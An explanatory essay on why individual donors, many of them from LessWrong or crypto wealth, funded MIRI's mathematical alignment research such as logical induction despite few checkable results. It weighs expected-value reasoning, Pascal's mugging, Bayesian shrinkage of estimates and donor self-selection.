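# Why individual donors funded alignment theory with few checkable results

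## The donors, the research they paid for, and what could be checked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. It relied largely on gifts from individuals for most of its first two decades. From 2013, those gifts went mainly to alignment theory, which is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, done largely without experiments on existing systems. Several hundred people a year donated, even though the resulting papers and theorems gave them very little evidence of whether the world had become any safer.

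Among the groups that have worked on alignment theory, MIRI has left the fullest public record of its plans, results and donors, so it is the natural case to study. It also had a well-known founder and an online community that grew up around his essays, so its donors may differ from those of other theory groups.

### From essays to mathematics

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what he called "Friendly AI", which is now called alignment.

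Research was only part of what MIRI did over the next decade. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a programming language that MIRI gave up in 2003, the Singularity Summit conferences of 2006 to 2012, and the 2009 launch of the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky seeded the forum with the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality.

MIRI's descriptions of this period do not quite agree. MIRI (2025), in an appeal for funds, named technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Its more specific 2024 update gives community-building as the primary focus from about 2006 to 2012. MIRI's output fits the 2024 version better, since its *2013 in Review* reports that 2013 alone brought roughly as much public Friendly AI research as all the earlier years combined. Donors were therefore paying largely for essays, conferences and community-building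 in 2008, and chiefly for mathematics in 2015.

In early 2013, when it took its new name, MIRI handed the Summit to Singularity University, spun off its rationality training as a separate organisation, and focused on mathematical research. MIRI (2013) gave practical reasons. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already doing public outreach and had prestige that MIRI could not match. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy, whereas a small mathematics workshop cost about $5,000. It was also easier to interest academics in mathematics, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without thinking it socially important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

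MIRI published its theoretical agenda in 2014. In 2017 it moved its main effort to research that involved more engineering. It kept most of this work private under a policy it announced in 2018, and in December 2020 it reported that the effort had largely failed. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published a bestselling book warning about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Outsiders can see at least some of what a publicity campaign achieves, in sales, press coverage and meetings with legislators, but it is harder for them to check what the money spent on theory achieved.

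### Who gave

In April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* page showed a count of 4,813 contributors. It names fewer than 200 of them, those who had given at least $5,000 and were willing to be listed. The page is an imperfect guide to individual donors because its totals include matching money that gifts brought in, it lists institutions alongside individuals, and it omits Brian and Sabine Atkins, who were patrons from the start.

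The next patrons after the Atkinses came from the technology business. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and his foundation eventually gave a total of $1.6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, ran a similar challenge with the entrepreneur Edwin Evans in 2010–11, and has also given about $1.6 million. These sums, though small by the standards of big philanthropy, were large for an organisation that had only a handful of people in those years.

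Far more donors were people of ordinary means who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars from their salaries. Many had found MIRI through LessWrong. MIRI reported that 251 donors gave $589,248 in its autumn 2016 fundraiser, an average of about $2,350 each. The typical donor probably gave less, since a few large gifts pull an average up. According to MIRI (2017), 571 funders contributed over the whole of that year, and more than $180,000 came through employers matching their staff's donations.

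Donors with cryptocurrency then began to give to MIRI. Jed McCaleb, who had created the Ripple payment system, gave about $500,000 worth of its currency in early 2014. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. The largest gift from any individual came in 2021, when an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in tokens of MakerDAO, an Ethereum lending system, on condition that MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year until 2024. That was more than nine times the Thiel Foundation's total giving to MIRI. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists twelve donors who have given at least $500,000, and five of them made or held their money in cryptocurrency. In a footnote to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI wrote that it had received substantial support from crypto-linked donors in boom years, and that the downturn of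 late 2025 may have reduced this support.

Most of the donors had moderate means, but much of the money came from a few rich ones. The reasons a programmer gave $1,000 each December may not explain why an early Ethereum investor gave $15 million. Institutions began giving later. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016 and has since given more than any named individual.

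### Agent foundations and logical induction

MIRI's main theoretical programme, agent foundations, studies how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust its own reasoning. It is based on the idea that a very capable AI would have to reason about computer programs, including itself, and that the existing mathematics of rational thought fails in such cases. A good example of what donors funded is a result that MIRI, in its review of 2016, called possibly its most significant technical one to date.

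Suppose a computer is about to print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Reasoning alone is enough to predict the output, but the answer is uncertain until someone has done the reasoning. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

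A mathematician can think a conjecture likely on good but incomplete evidence. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked what it would mean to make such judgments well, and they based their answer on a stock market.

Imagine a share for every sentence of mathematics. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner posts prices for the shares. Meanwhile a slow process of deduction keeps releasing newly proved theorems. Traders look at the prices and place orders, and each trader is a computer program that has to work out its strategy in reasonable time. (In technical terms, its running time may grow only as a polynomial in the number of days gone by.)

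If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a few dollars before the proof appeared, then make 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. Gains and losses count as possible if they occur under any assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems released so far have not ruled out. If a sentence and its double negation sell at different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what either means. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no trader of this kind can exploit them.

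The central theorem is that such prices exist and that a computer can calculate them for any process of deduction. The proof constructs them by listing every efficient trader, giving each a budget, and combining them into one trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day's prices are then chosen so that the combined trader makes almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to respond to price changes without sudden jumps. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

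Under the criterion, each price settles down over time, and the final prices are consistent, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The claims that it does so on input 1, on input 2, and so on are quick to write down, but checking them may take longer and longer. The criterion guarantees that the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* approaches $1, even if that claim won't be proved until much later. And if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches ten cents, a sensible price for one of ten possible digits.

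These guarantees concern the long run, and the paper proves that nobody can compute in advance how long that will be. A user can't calculate, for example, the day by which the price of a provable sentence will have risen to 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged the consequences, describing their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Three things one might check

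A donor who helped pay for this theorem might want to know whether it is correct, whether it bears on the safety of real AI systems, and whether it has lowered the risk that prompted the donation. People call all three "results" when they raise funds or argue about fundraising, but an outsider can test some of them far more fully than others.

Correctness is the easiest thing to check, because the definitions and proofs are public and anyone with enough training in logic can go through them line by line. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gave an address for reporting errors and said there were undoubtedly some left. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in 2017. Most donors could not have checked the proofs themselves, but a mathematician with no interest in AI risk could do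 it for them, so they did not have to take MIRI's word for it.

That advantage has a limit. Part of the 2013 case for mathematics was that people would work on mathematical problems without sharing MIRI's worries, so their approval of the work gave a donor no evidence about those worries. Gowers's attention was evidence that a piece of mathematics was interesting, but not that it would help anyone build a safe machine.

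Deciding whether a result is relevant takes judgement, even within the theory itself. Garrabrant and colleagues said it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, so they collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner. Their algorithm has twelve of them. They had designed it to have only two, and the other ten followed as consequences, which suggests that their criterion captures something real. However, the five missing properties include the two an engineer would ask about first, that the method should run efficiently and that it should direct its reasoning to the claims a decision depends on.

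The argument that the theorem matters for AI rests on an analogy with Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Solomonoff described a perfect method of prediction that no computer can run, but its basic recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in practical statistics and machine learning. Logical induction might play the same part for reasoning about mathematics and programs, and engineers might find it easier to make a practical system reliable if they could relate it to an ideal whose behaviour they understood. MIRI also suggested that the theory could help systems learn what people want. A system that watches someone blunder at chess should conclude that the player failed to see the consequences, and a model of limited reasoners would let it do so. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but the fact that Solomonoff's impractical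 theory became useful doesn't show that logical induction will.

Later developments have settled little. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses how programs that can inspect one another might cooperate, and still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Ten years on, people who do this kind of mathematics still discuss the idea, but being included in a survey of open problems is far from being used in a working system.

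MIRI was open about this. Its case for the work rested on what Soares (2018) called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense. On this view, solutions to the theoretical problems were meant to help the people who would one day have to build a safe AI think clearly about it, rather than tell them how to build it. Soares described MIRI's newer research as approaching the same sort of problem in new ways. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in it, and he accepted that progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument for the moment. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who thought the work vital but said MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" if she lacked the concept of deconfusion. Donors had to decide whether they agreed with her, and informed people reached different conclusions.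 Open Philanthropy's reviewers, for example, had serious reservations about the agenda in 2016.

When the gifts were made, no one could observe whether the work lowered the risk, because the risk came from machines that did not yet exist. Measuring a theorem's effect would require knowing how those machines turned out and how they would have turned out without it. MIRI graded its own progress each year, and for 2016 it gave itself "sizable" on logical uncertainty and "weak-to-modest" on specifying human values. These grades were candid, but they measured progress through a research agenda that MIRI had written. By 2024 its leaders thought that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. This was also a judgement by insiders, and outsiders would have been no better able to test the opposite claim.

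### The puzzle

Donations to MIRI paid for workshops, papers and at least one theorem that specialists took seriously. Someone who gives to a mathematics institute can be satisfied with theorems. But MIRI's stated purpose was to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well, and its donors believed they were paying for that. It is puzzling that they kept funding theory for many years when few of the results could help an outsider judge whether the money was serving that purpose.

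Part of this is true of all basic research, and of any charity that tries to prevent a rare disaster. Nobody can point to a nuclear war that a disarmament group averted. MIRI's case stands out for its combination of an invisible effect, disagreement about relevance among people who had studied the research, and funding decisions made by private individuals, most of whom could not follow the proofs.

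There are five main explanations. One is expected-value reasoning: a donor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and when humanity's survival is at stake, even a small chance of helping can seem worth more than a sure benefit elsewhere. Another is that the donors were self-selected, having accepted the premises of the work before they thought of giving, so the lack of proof did not trouble them as it did outsiders. A third is trust in Yudkowsky. His essays had persuaded many readers that he thought more clearly than the experts, and these readers were willing to let him judge what research mattered. Community identity may also have played a part, since giving to MIRI was a way for LessWrong regulars to belong and to support their friends. Finally, it may have been nobody's job to check the results, because private donors do not have to justify their giving to anyone.

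These explanations can all be true of the same donor. A LessWrong reader could have calculated the expected value using probabilities he took from Yudkowsky, liked the answer because his friends had reached it too, and never met anyone who was obliged to question it. But the explanations imply different behaviour. A donor moved by expected value should give less when the chance of success falls, and should care a great deal about where that probability came from, while a donor moved by loyalty may give more when the news is bad.

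## Expected value: a small chance of a very large benefit

Suppose a donor believes that an AI far more capable than people could end human life, and that hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. The donor doesn't need to think that MIRI will probably succeed. When everyone's life is at stake, even a modest improvement in the odds is worth a great deal of money, and the first people to work on a neglected problem have the best chance of finding something useful. A lack of results is then not a strong objection, because the donor knew they were paying for a chance of success and that the work might fail.

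In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the stakes by calculating how many people might live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10 trillion stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom thought the size of the possible future was a much stronger reason to be careful than to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose almost nothing compared with never reaching them. He estimated that lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. MIRI also shifted its focus from speed to safety at about the same time.

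Many people don't regard the failure to create a happy person as a loss at all. Bostrom also considered what follows if only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter. Extinction would then cost each of the six billion or so people alive at the time about 40 years of life on average. He put this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who held this view would have to work out where their own efforts could do the most good. (The stakes rise again if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the far future, which Bostrom thought possible.)

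### Counting only the living

The argument can be made by counting only the 8 billion people alive today, without any future people who might live in distant galaxies. A hypothetical $20 million research programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $25 each. The cost per life rises quickly if the programme reduces the risk by less.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
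|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $25 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $25,000 |

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in the early 2010s that its leading malaria charity saved a life for about $1,600, a figure it expected to rise. At that price, the research programme saves more lives per dollar in expectation if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 640,000. The top row meets this condition and the bottom row doesn't, so whether a donor should fund the research or mosquito nets depends on which row they believe.

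Nobody can measure which row is right, for the same reasons that nobody could observe whether MIRI's theorems lowered the risk.

Bostrom's future people are so numerous that, once a donor counts them in full, the bottom row looks like good value too, and so would a row a billion times less favourable. The probability then hardly seems to matter, which some people find persuasive and others take as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

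### Anna Salamon's estimate

Anna Salamon, then on MIRI's research staff, gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an uncontrolled surge in machine intelligence would kill everyone and that a controlled one could save them. She thought people could already make progress on control through work in moral psychology, theoretical computer science and the study of human decisions.

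The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event live, reported that in the closing talk she put the risk from AI at 7 percent, with about 7 billion lives affected, and advised people to fund AI research and MIRI. The reporter thought the figures were silly. On one slide, she estimated the return on funding at something like 800 lives per $100.

Seven percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected deaths, and at eight lives per dollar, about $61 million would prevent all of them. Salamon therefore assumed either that a fairly small sum could remove the whole danger, or that the first dollars would do far more good than later ones. At her rate, the $20 million programme in the example would lower the risk of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points, roughly 230 times the reduction in the table's top row.

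Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she said the bargain seemed robust, and might be about a tenth as good if AI developed gradually. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, later said it was not nearly that robust. Salamon agreed, and said her estimate had fallen but was still high.

One of her defenders also pointed out that she had been estimating the value of work towards a good outcome in general, and that MIRI was following only one route to it. That is fair, but it means that anyone who took eight lives per dollar as the return on a gift to MIRI was assuming that MIRI's route was as good as the average. At least one LessWrong reader was ready to do so, and wrote during MIRI's summer 2011 fundraiser that if the figure was true, the money would go to MIRI.

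To estimate how much MIRI's research would reduce the risk, a donor has to multiply several probabilities. The first is Salamon's 7 percent for the disaster. The other four are made up for illustration, though a thoughtful supporter might have offered something like them: a 10 percent chance that theory of MIRI's kind can help to prevent the disaster, a 5 percent chance that MIRI finds the part that helps, a 20 percent chance that the people who build the AI use it, and a 10 percent chance that nobody else would have found it in time. Multiplying the five numbers gives a reduction in risk of 7 in a million, which means the $20 million programme saves a life for about $360.

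The cost is about $29,000 a life if each of the four made-up figures is three times too high, and about $4.40 if each is three times too low. A donor would need very good evidence to tell a 10 percent chance from a 3 percent chance on any of these questions, and no such evidence existed. The research might also do harm. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky thought the research would most likely make no difference to the risk of extinction, but that if it did, it would increase that risk.

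### Tiny chances and fair chances

Supporters of MIRI have made two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that the stakes are high enough for even a tiny chance of success to justify a gift, and the other is that the chance is not tiny.

The argument from a tiny chance of a very large benefit faces a problem called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if the victim refuses. The victim thinks this is absurdly unlikely. But if the victim decides by multiplying the harm by its probability, the stranger can make handing over the $10 the better choice just by naming a large enough number of people.

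In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead and Karnofsky, who then ran GiveWell, discussed whether MIRI's donors were in the same position. Beckstead compared the donor to a voter. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet nobody thinks the voter is being mugged. A 1 in 10 million chance of lowering the risk to humanity by one percentage point is an expected reduction of 1 in a billion. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, since millions of people vote and very few were working on these risks.

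Beckstead's figure may be too high for the donation to count as Pascal's mugging, but at those odds it is still an expensive way to save lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people saves eight lives in expectation. A donor who gave $100,000 over a career would be paying $12,500 for each, far more than GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. To prefer MIRI, that donor would have to believe the odds were better or give a lot of weight to future generations.

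Karnofsky replied that low probabilities didn't bother him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he couldn't say that MIRI's chance of success was above any particular threshold, however low, and he suspected that he was reluctant to give lower figures only because human brains are bad at assigning extremely small probabilities to vague stories. Beckstead thought that a person can be sure of a minimum without having an exact estimate. For instance, he had no idea how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or more. Karnofsky accepted that someone confident that MIRI's chance of success was above 0.01 percent would reach a different conclusion. So they disagreed largely about whether anyone could defend a minimum for MIRI.

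Karnofsky reported in 2012 that two of MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and its former president Michael Vassar, rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified donating. He understood them to mean that people should support MIRI only if they thought it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Yet he also said that MIRI's supporters commonly told him it would be a good investment at even a tiny probability of success, however weak its arguments and staff. These supporters were talking to a sceptic, so they may have granted him low odds for the sake of argument while privately thinking the odds were much better.

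Donors and supporters who explained themselves elsewhere tended to sound more confident. Peter Thiel, quoted in MIRI's 2011 appeal, talked like an investor looking for places where a small amount of money makes a big difference, and called MIRI "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". In one LessWrong discussion, a supporter estimated that, if the future went well, there was a more than 10 percent and perhaps 50 percent chance that MIRI would prove to have been valuable. A MIRI research fellow replied that this was much too high if "valuable" meant making the difference between survival and disaster.

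The research fellow still thought MIRI was worth funding, and gave a better argument than the two usual ones. Governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, even though the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was around 1 in 100 million. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, but they still deserve money. A charity of moderate size could therefore be worth funding even if its chance of success were far below 10 percent, and the case for it need not rely on the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

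When supporters said that the chance was not tiny, they often meant the chance of disaster, but the value of a gift depends on how much it changes that chance. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard might therefore be 99 percent sure that AI will kill everyone and also doubt that a dozen mathematicians in Berkeley could solve the problem.

### Why a rough estimate should shrink

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that even a donor who has settled on a number should not take it at face value. He objected to people treating a wild guess and a careful measurement alike when both gave the same figure, not to expected value as a goal.

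He started with restaurants. Most people would rather eat at one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three perfect reviews give a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

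The same idea works for charities. Before hearing about a particular charity, a donor has some idea of how much good donations usually do. Statisticians call this a prior. Let it follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and variance *s*². Someone then offers an estimate *e* for this charity, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with variance *v*. Bayes's rule averages the two, weighting each by one over its variance so that the vaguer one counts for less:

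adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*v*) / (1/*s*² + 1/*v*) = (*m*·*v* + *e*·*s*²) / (*s*² + *v*)

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out this adjustment for GiveWell. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one unit is the typical spread in value among ordinary actions. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 5 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.1 if its error has a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 1,000 whose error has a standard deviation of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up with a hundredth of the smaller claim's value.

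In general, an estimate of *X* with an error of *X* shrinks to *X*/(*X*² + 1). When *X* is above 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, so a mugger weakens his case by making a bigger threat. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred and so deserves more attention.

The adjustment depends heavily on the error growing along with the claim. If the estimate of 1,000 had an error of only 10, the adjustment would reduce it to 9.9, still far above what ordinary actions achieve. The adjustment also depends on the prior, which is a matter of judgement. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky did not know whether a prior for a deworming charity should be based on other deworming charities, on health charities or on all attempts to do good.

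Critics on LessWrong objected to the bell curve because its tails are very thin, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the middle. Under the prior above, the chance that an action is worth more than 1,000 units is less than 1 in 10^217,000, which is an astonishing level of certainty. One critic argued that a reasonable prior should favour simple descriptions of the world, and that physical laws permitting enormous payoffs are hardly more complicated to describe than laws permitting only small ones. A prior built on this idea has heavy tails, so it gives enormous payoffs much more probability than a bell curve does.

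The Cauchy distribution shows how much this matters. It is also centred on 0 and has half its probability within one unit of 0, but it falls away much more slowly than the bell curve and gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 to values above 1,000. With this prior, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 shrinks only to about 980, whereas with the bell curve it would shrink to 0.1.

With an error of 1,000, the same estimate shrinks to about 0.95. That is nearly a thousand times the result with a bell curve, but still a tiny fraction of the original claim. The result stays close to 0.95 for larger claims if the error grows in proportion, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. With even heavier tails, exaggerating would help him, and the original problem would return.

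The heavy-tailed reply therefore works much better for a donor who has a fairly precise estimate, and a donor to MIRI did not have one. Four guesses, each uncertain by a factor of three, put the cost per life between just under $5 and nearly $30,000. Only evidence about whether the theory was useful could have narrowed that range.

GiveWell also worried about what would happen if most donors took expected-value estimates literally. A person might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Charities would have a strong incentive to announce that they were working on the most valuable problems and to say little about their progress. Few people would pay for a sceptical review, because a review is worth its cost only if it might redirect the money, and a donor who thinks nothing else comes close in value won't expect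 it to. Such donors would tolerate uncheckable research indefinitely, and the researchers would feel little pressure to make it easier to check.

### The next dollar

Careful donors ask what their own gift would add, given what everyone else is already doing. As a result, they may favour a group whose work only partly convinces them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, first gave to MIRI in 2016. He had talked with its researchers on and off for about three years and read some of their papers, but he did not fully endorse their approach. His opinion of it had improved only slightly, but the rest of the field had changed more. A few years earlier he had thought that bringing AI safety into mainstream AI research was more urgent than MIRI's kind of abstract work. By 2016 mainstream safety work was growing quickly, and he thought it needed skilled people more than money. MIRI had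 been training new researchers and had just missed its fundraising target, so extra money would probably lead to extra research. He guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for allocating money as opposed to labour, though he was very unsure of the number.

Cotton-Barratt was not convinced by any research agenda, including MIRI's, and took this as a reason for the field to try several. MIRI's share of the field was shrinking as others arrived, so an extra dollar to MIRI did more to keep the research varied. He also expected commercial pressure to draw people towards short-term problems, leaving altruists to fund long-term theory. He might have preferred to support the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but knew of no direct way to do so.

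Cotton-Barratt did not estimate a cost per life saved or appeal to tiny probabilities. A former MIRI executive, by then working at Open Philanthropy, also gave to MIRI that year and remarked on how similar their reasons were. Donors can use this kind of reasoning to choose a particular group, which they cannot do with the argument from stakes alone. But it required years of familiarity with the field, and Cotton-Barratt still had to take some of MIRI's intuitions on trust. It also depended on the circumstances of 2016. If MIRI had had plenty of money, or if mainstream safety work had been short of it, the same reasoning could have led him to donate elsewhere.

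Another donor, who has written publicly about these choices for a decade, saw similar stakes but ended up funding protests. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), this donor found the case for protecting the long-term future rationally convincing but emotionally unappealing, partly because of the vast suffering of animals today. In 2025 the donor put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent and called misaligned AI the biggest threat to human survival. But technical research already attracted far more support than policy and advocacy, and the donor didn't expect alignment researchers to work out how to prevent extinction. The donor's top choice among tax-deductible charities was PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

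The donor did not expect a campaign for a pause to succeed but thought every other plan was worse. This is expected-value reasoning about an unlikely success, much like the reasoning that had once favoured theory. MIRI was the donor's second choice in 2015 and was still a finalist in 2025, when its book and policy work appealed to the donor. High stakes had held the donor's attention for years, but they had not settled whether to fund theorems or demonstrations.

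### From the cause to the group

Karnofsky had noticed this weakness in 2010. Most arguments he heard for charities working on human extinction seemed to apply equally well whatever the charity planned to do and whoever worked there. Two years later he added that donors who care about a cause don't have a good reason to fund an organisation just because no one else is working on that cause. They could instead put their money into a fund reserved for reducing extinction risks and wait for a better opportunity.

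If the early years of a field matter most, donors lose something by waiting, and someone has to give first. But a donor who gives now needs some account of how the money will reduce the risk. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, written when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, supplied one. The goal was to persuade as many AI researchers as possible to take safety seriously. Blog posts had already persuaded those who were easiest to convince, and the hardest might need years of friendship with someone who cared about the subject. Many of those in between would be persuaded if machine learning and computer science journals published plenty of good safety papers by many different authors. Neither MIRI nor anyone else had the staff and money to produce those papers.

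Outsiders could at least partly check a plan like this by counting the papers and asking researchers whether they had changed their minds. But the plan would not necessarily be a reason to fund agent foundations. A donor who wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers might do better to pay graduate students at several universities to write about the systems those researchers were already building.

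To prefer MIRI's theory, a donor had to hold the more specific belief that the decisive problems were mathematical ones about idealised agents, and that MIRI's researchers were good at finding them. Acting on that belief would be extremely valuable if it were true, but the expected-value argument gives no reason to hold it. Few donors could judge the mathematics themselves, so most had to rely on someone they trusted.

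## Shared beliefs and self-selection

Most people who came across the case for MIRI's research rejected it or gave it little thought. MIRI raised its money from the few who accepted it, and they already had reasons not to expect quick results.

### From readers to donors

Suppose 10,000 reasonable people read the case for alignment theory, and each honestly estimates how much good the research does. The evidence is thin, so their estimates vary along a bell curve. A reader donates only if their estimate is more than two standard deviations above the average. Otherwise, they would rather spend the money on something else.

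About 230 of the 10,000 will donate. Their average estimate is nearly 2.4 standard deviations above the whole group's average, so if the group's average is about right, every donor has overestimated the research. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly or misleading anyone. Weaker evidence makes the error larger, because estimates then vary more and the most enthusiastic readers overestimate by more.

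The numbers are invented, but a charity with as few donors as MIRI needs only a tiny part of the public to agree with it. The group's average could also be wrong, and the enthusiasts could have noticed something that everyone else missed. Knowing that the donors selected themselves isn't enough to determine whether they or the average was right.

The beliefs that led people to give also affected how they interpreted later evidence. Donors who thought the problem was neglected expected few leading AI researchers to endorse MIRI's work, though an outsider might count that against MIRI. Donors who thought the problem was very hard expected slow progress, and those who thought dangerous machines were still decades away didn't expect practical uses yet. Each of these inferences is sensible on its own, but a donor who made all of them could go many years without seeing anything that looked like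 a reason to stop giving. The main exception would be bad news from MIRI itself, such as its 2020 announcement that its newer research effort had largely failed.

### One donor's account

After its best fundraising year up to then, MIRI asked its donors what it had done right. It published one anonymous reply in January 2014 as *Donor Story #1*.

Before MIRI persuaded this donor, discussions on LessWrong had convinced them that making advanced AI safe was more urgent than the causes they had previously cared about. After that, they only had to decide where to put their effort. The donor read MIRI's blog and papers and checked some facts, but described this as largely "sanity-checking" by someone who had already decided to give.

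The donor chose MIRI because few people knew about the problem, and many of those who did dismissed it without understanding it. The donor's best example was Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of MIRI. Several of its objections, including a proposal about "tool AI", looked "transparently foolish" to the donor. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser then published replies that rejected the objections for much the same reasons the donor had. The donor came away trusting MIRI more, and saw the same thing happen in many smaller discussions.

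The donor praised Karnofsky's intelligence and work, and attributed what the donor saw as his misunderstandings to what LessWrong readers call inferential distance, the number of reasoning steps between someone who understands an idea and someone who has just met it. The donor had often argued for strange ideas and watched clever people get lost several steps before the real question, and so wasn't surprised that there were few suitable experts. The donor was also wary of other organisations with similar aims, because their leaders might misunderstand in the same ways.

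The donor had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's writing and so expected to be biased towards his views. They also called it a red flag that they were dismissing very intelligent people after little thought. After four months of research and reflection, they had more respect for the opposing views but kept the same conclusions. They still put off giving until MIRI's summer matching challenge gave them a deadline.

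The deadline gave the donor no new information about the research, so it explains the timing of the gift better than the reason for it. MIRI also chose to publish this story, and a series about successful fundraising would not have included someone who read Karnofsky's critique, found it convincing and stopped giving. The story is good evidence that donors like this existed, but it doesn't show how common they were.

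### When a critique raises confidence

It can be reasonable to trust an organisation more after reading an attack on it. Under Bayes's rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A reader might give a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that MIRI's worry is right but subtle. The reader expects a prominent critique to look mistaken 60 percent of the time if the worry is right, because critics will miss the point, and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong. One critique that looks mistaken therefore doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which raises the reader's confidence to 33 percent. Three such critiques would raise it from 20 to 67 percent, as long as each critic made a separate mistake rather than repeating the same misunderstanding.

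By the same figures, a reader should lose confidence in the worry if the critique looks sound. A critique should look sound 40 percent of the time if the worry is right and 70 percent of the time if it is wrong, so the odds fall to 1 to 7 and confidence drops to 12.5 percent. A reader who would have stayed at 20 percent in that case is not justified in going up to 33 percent when the critique looks bad.

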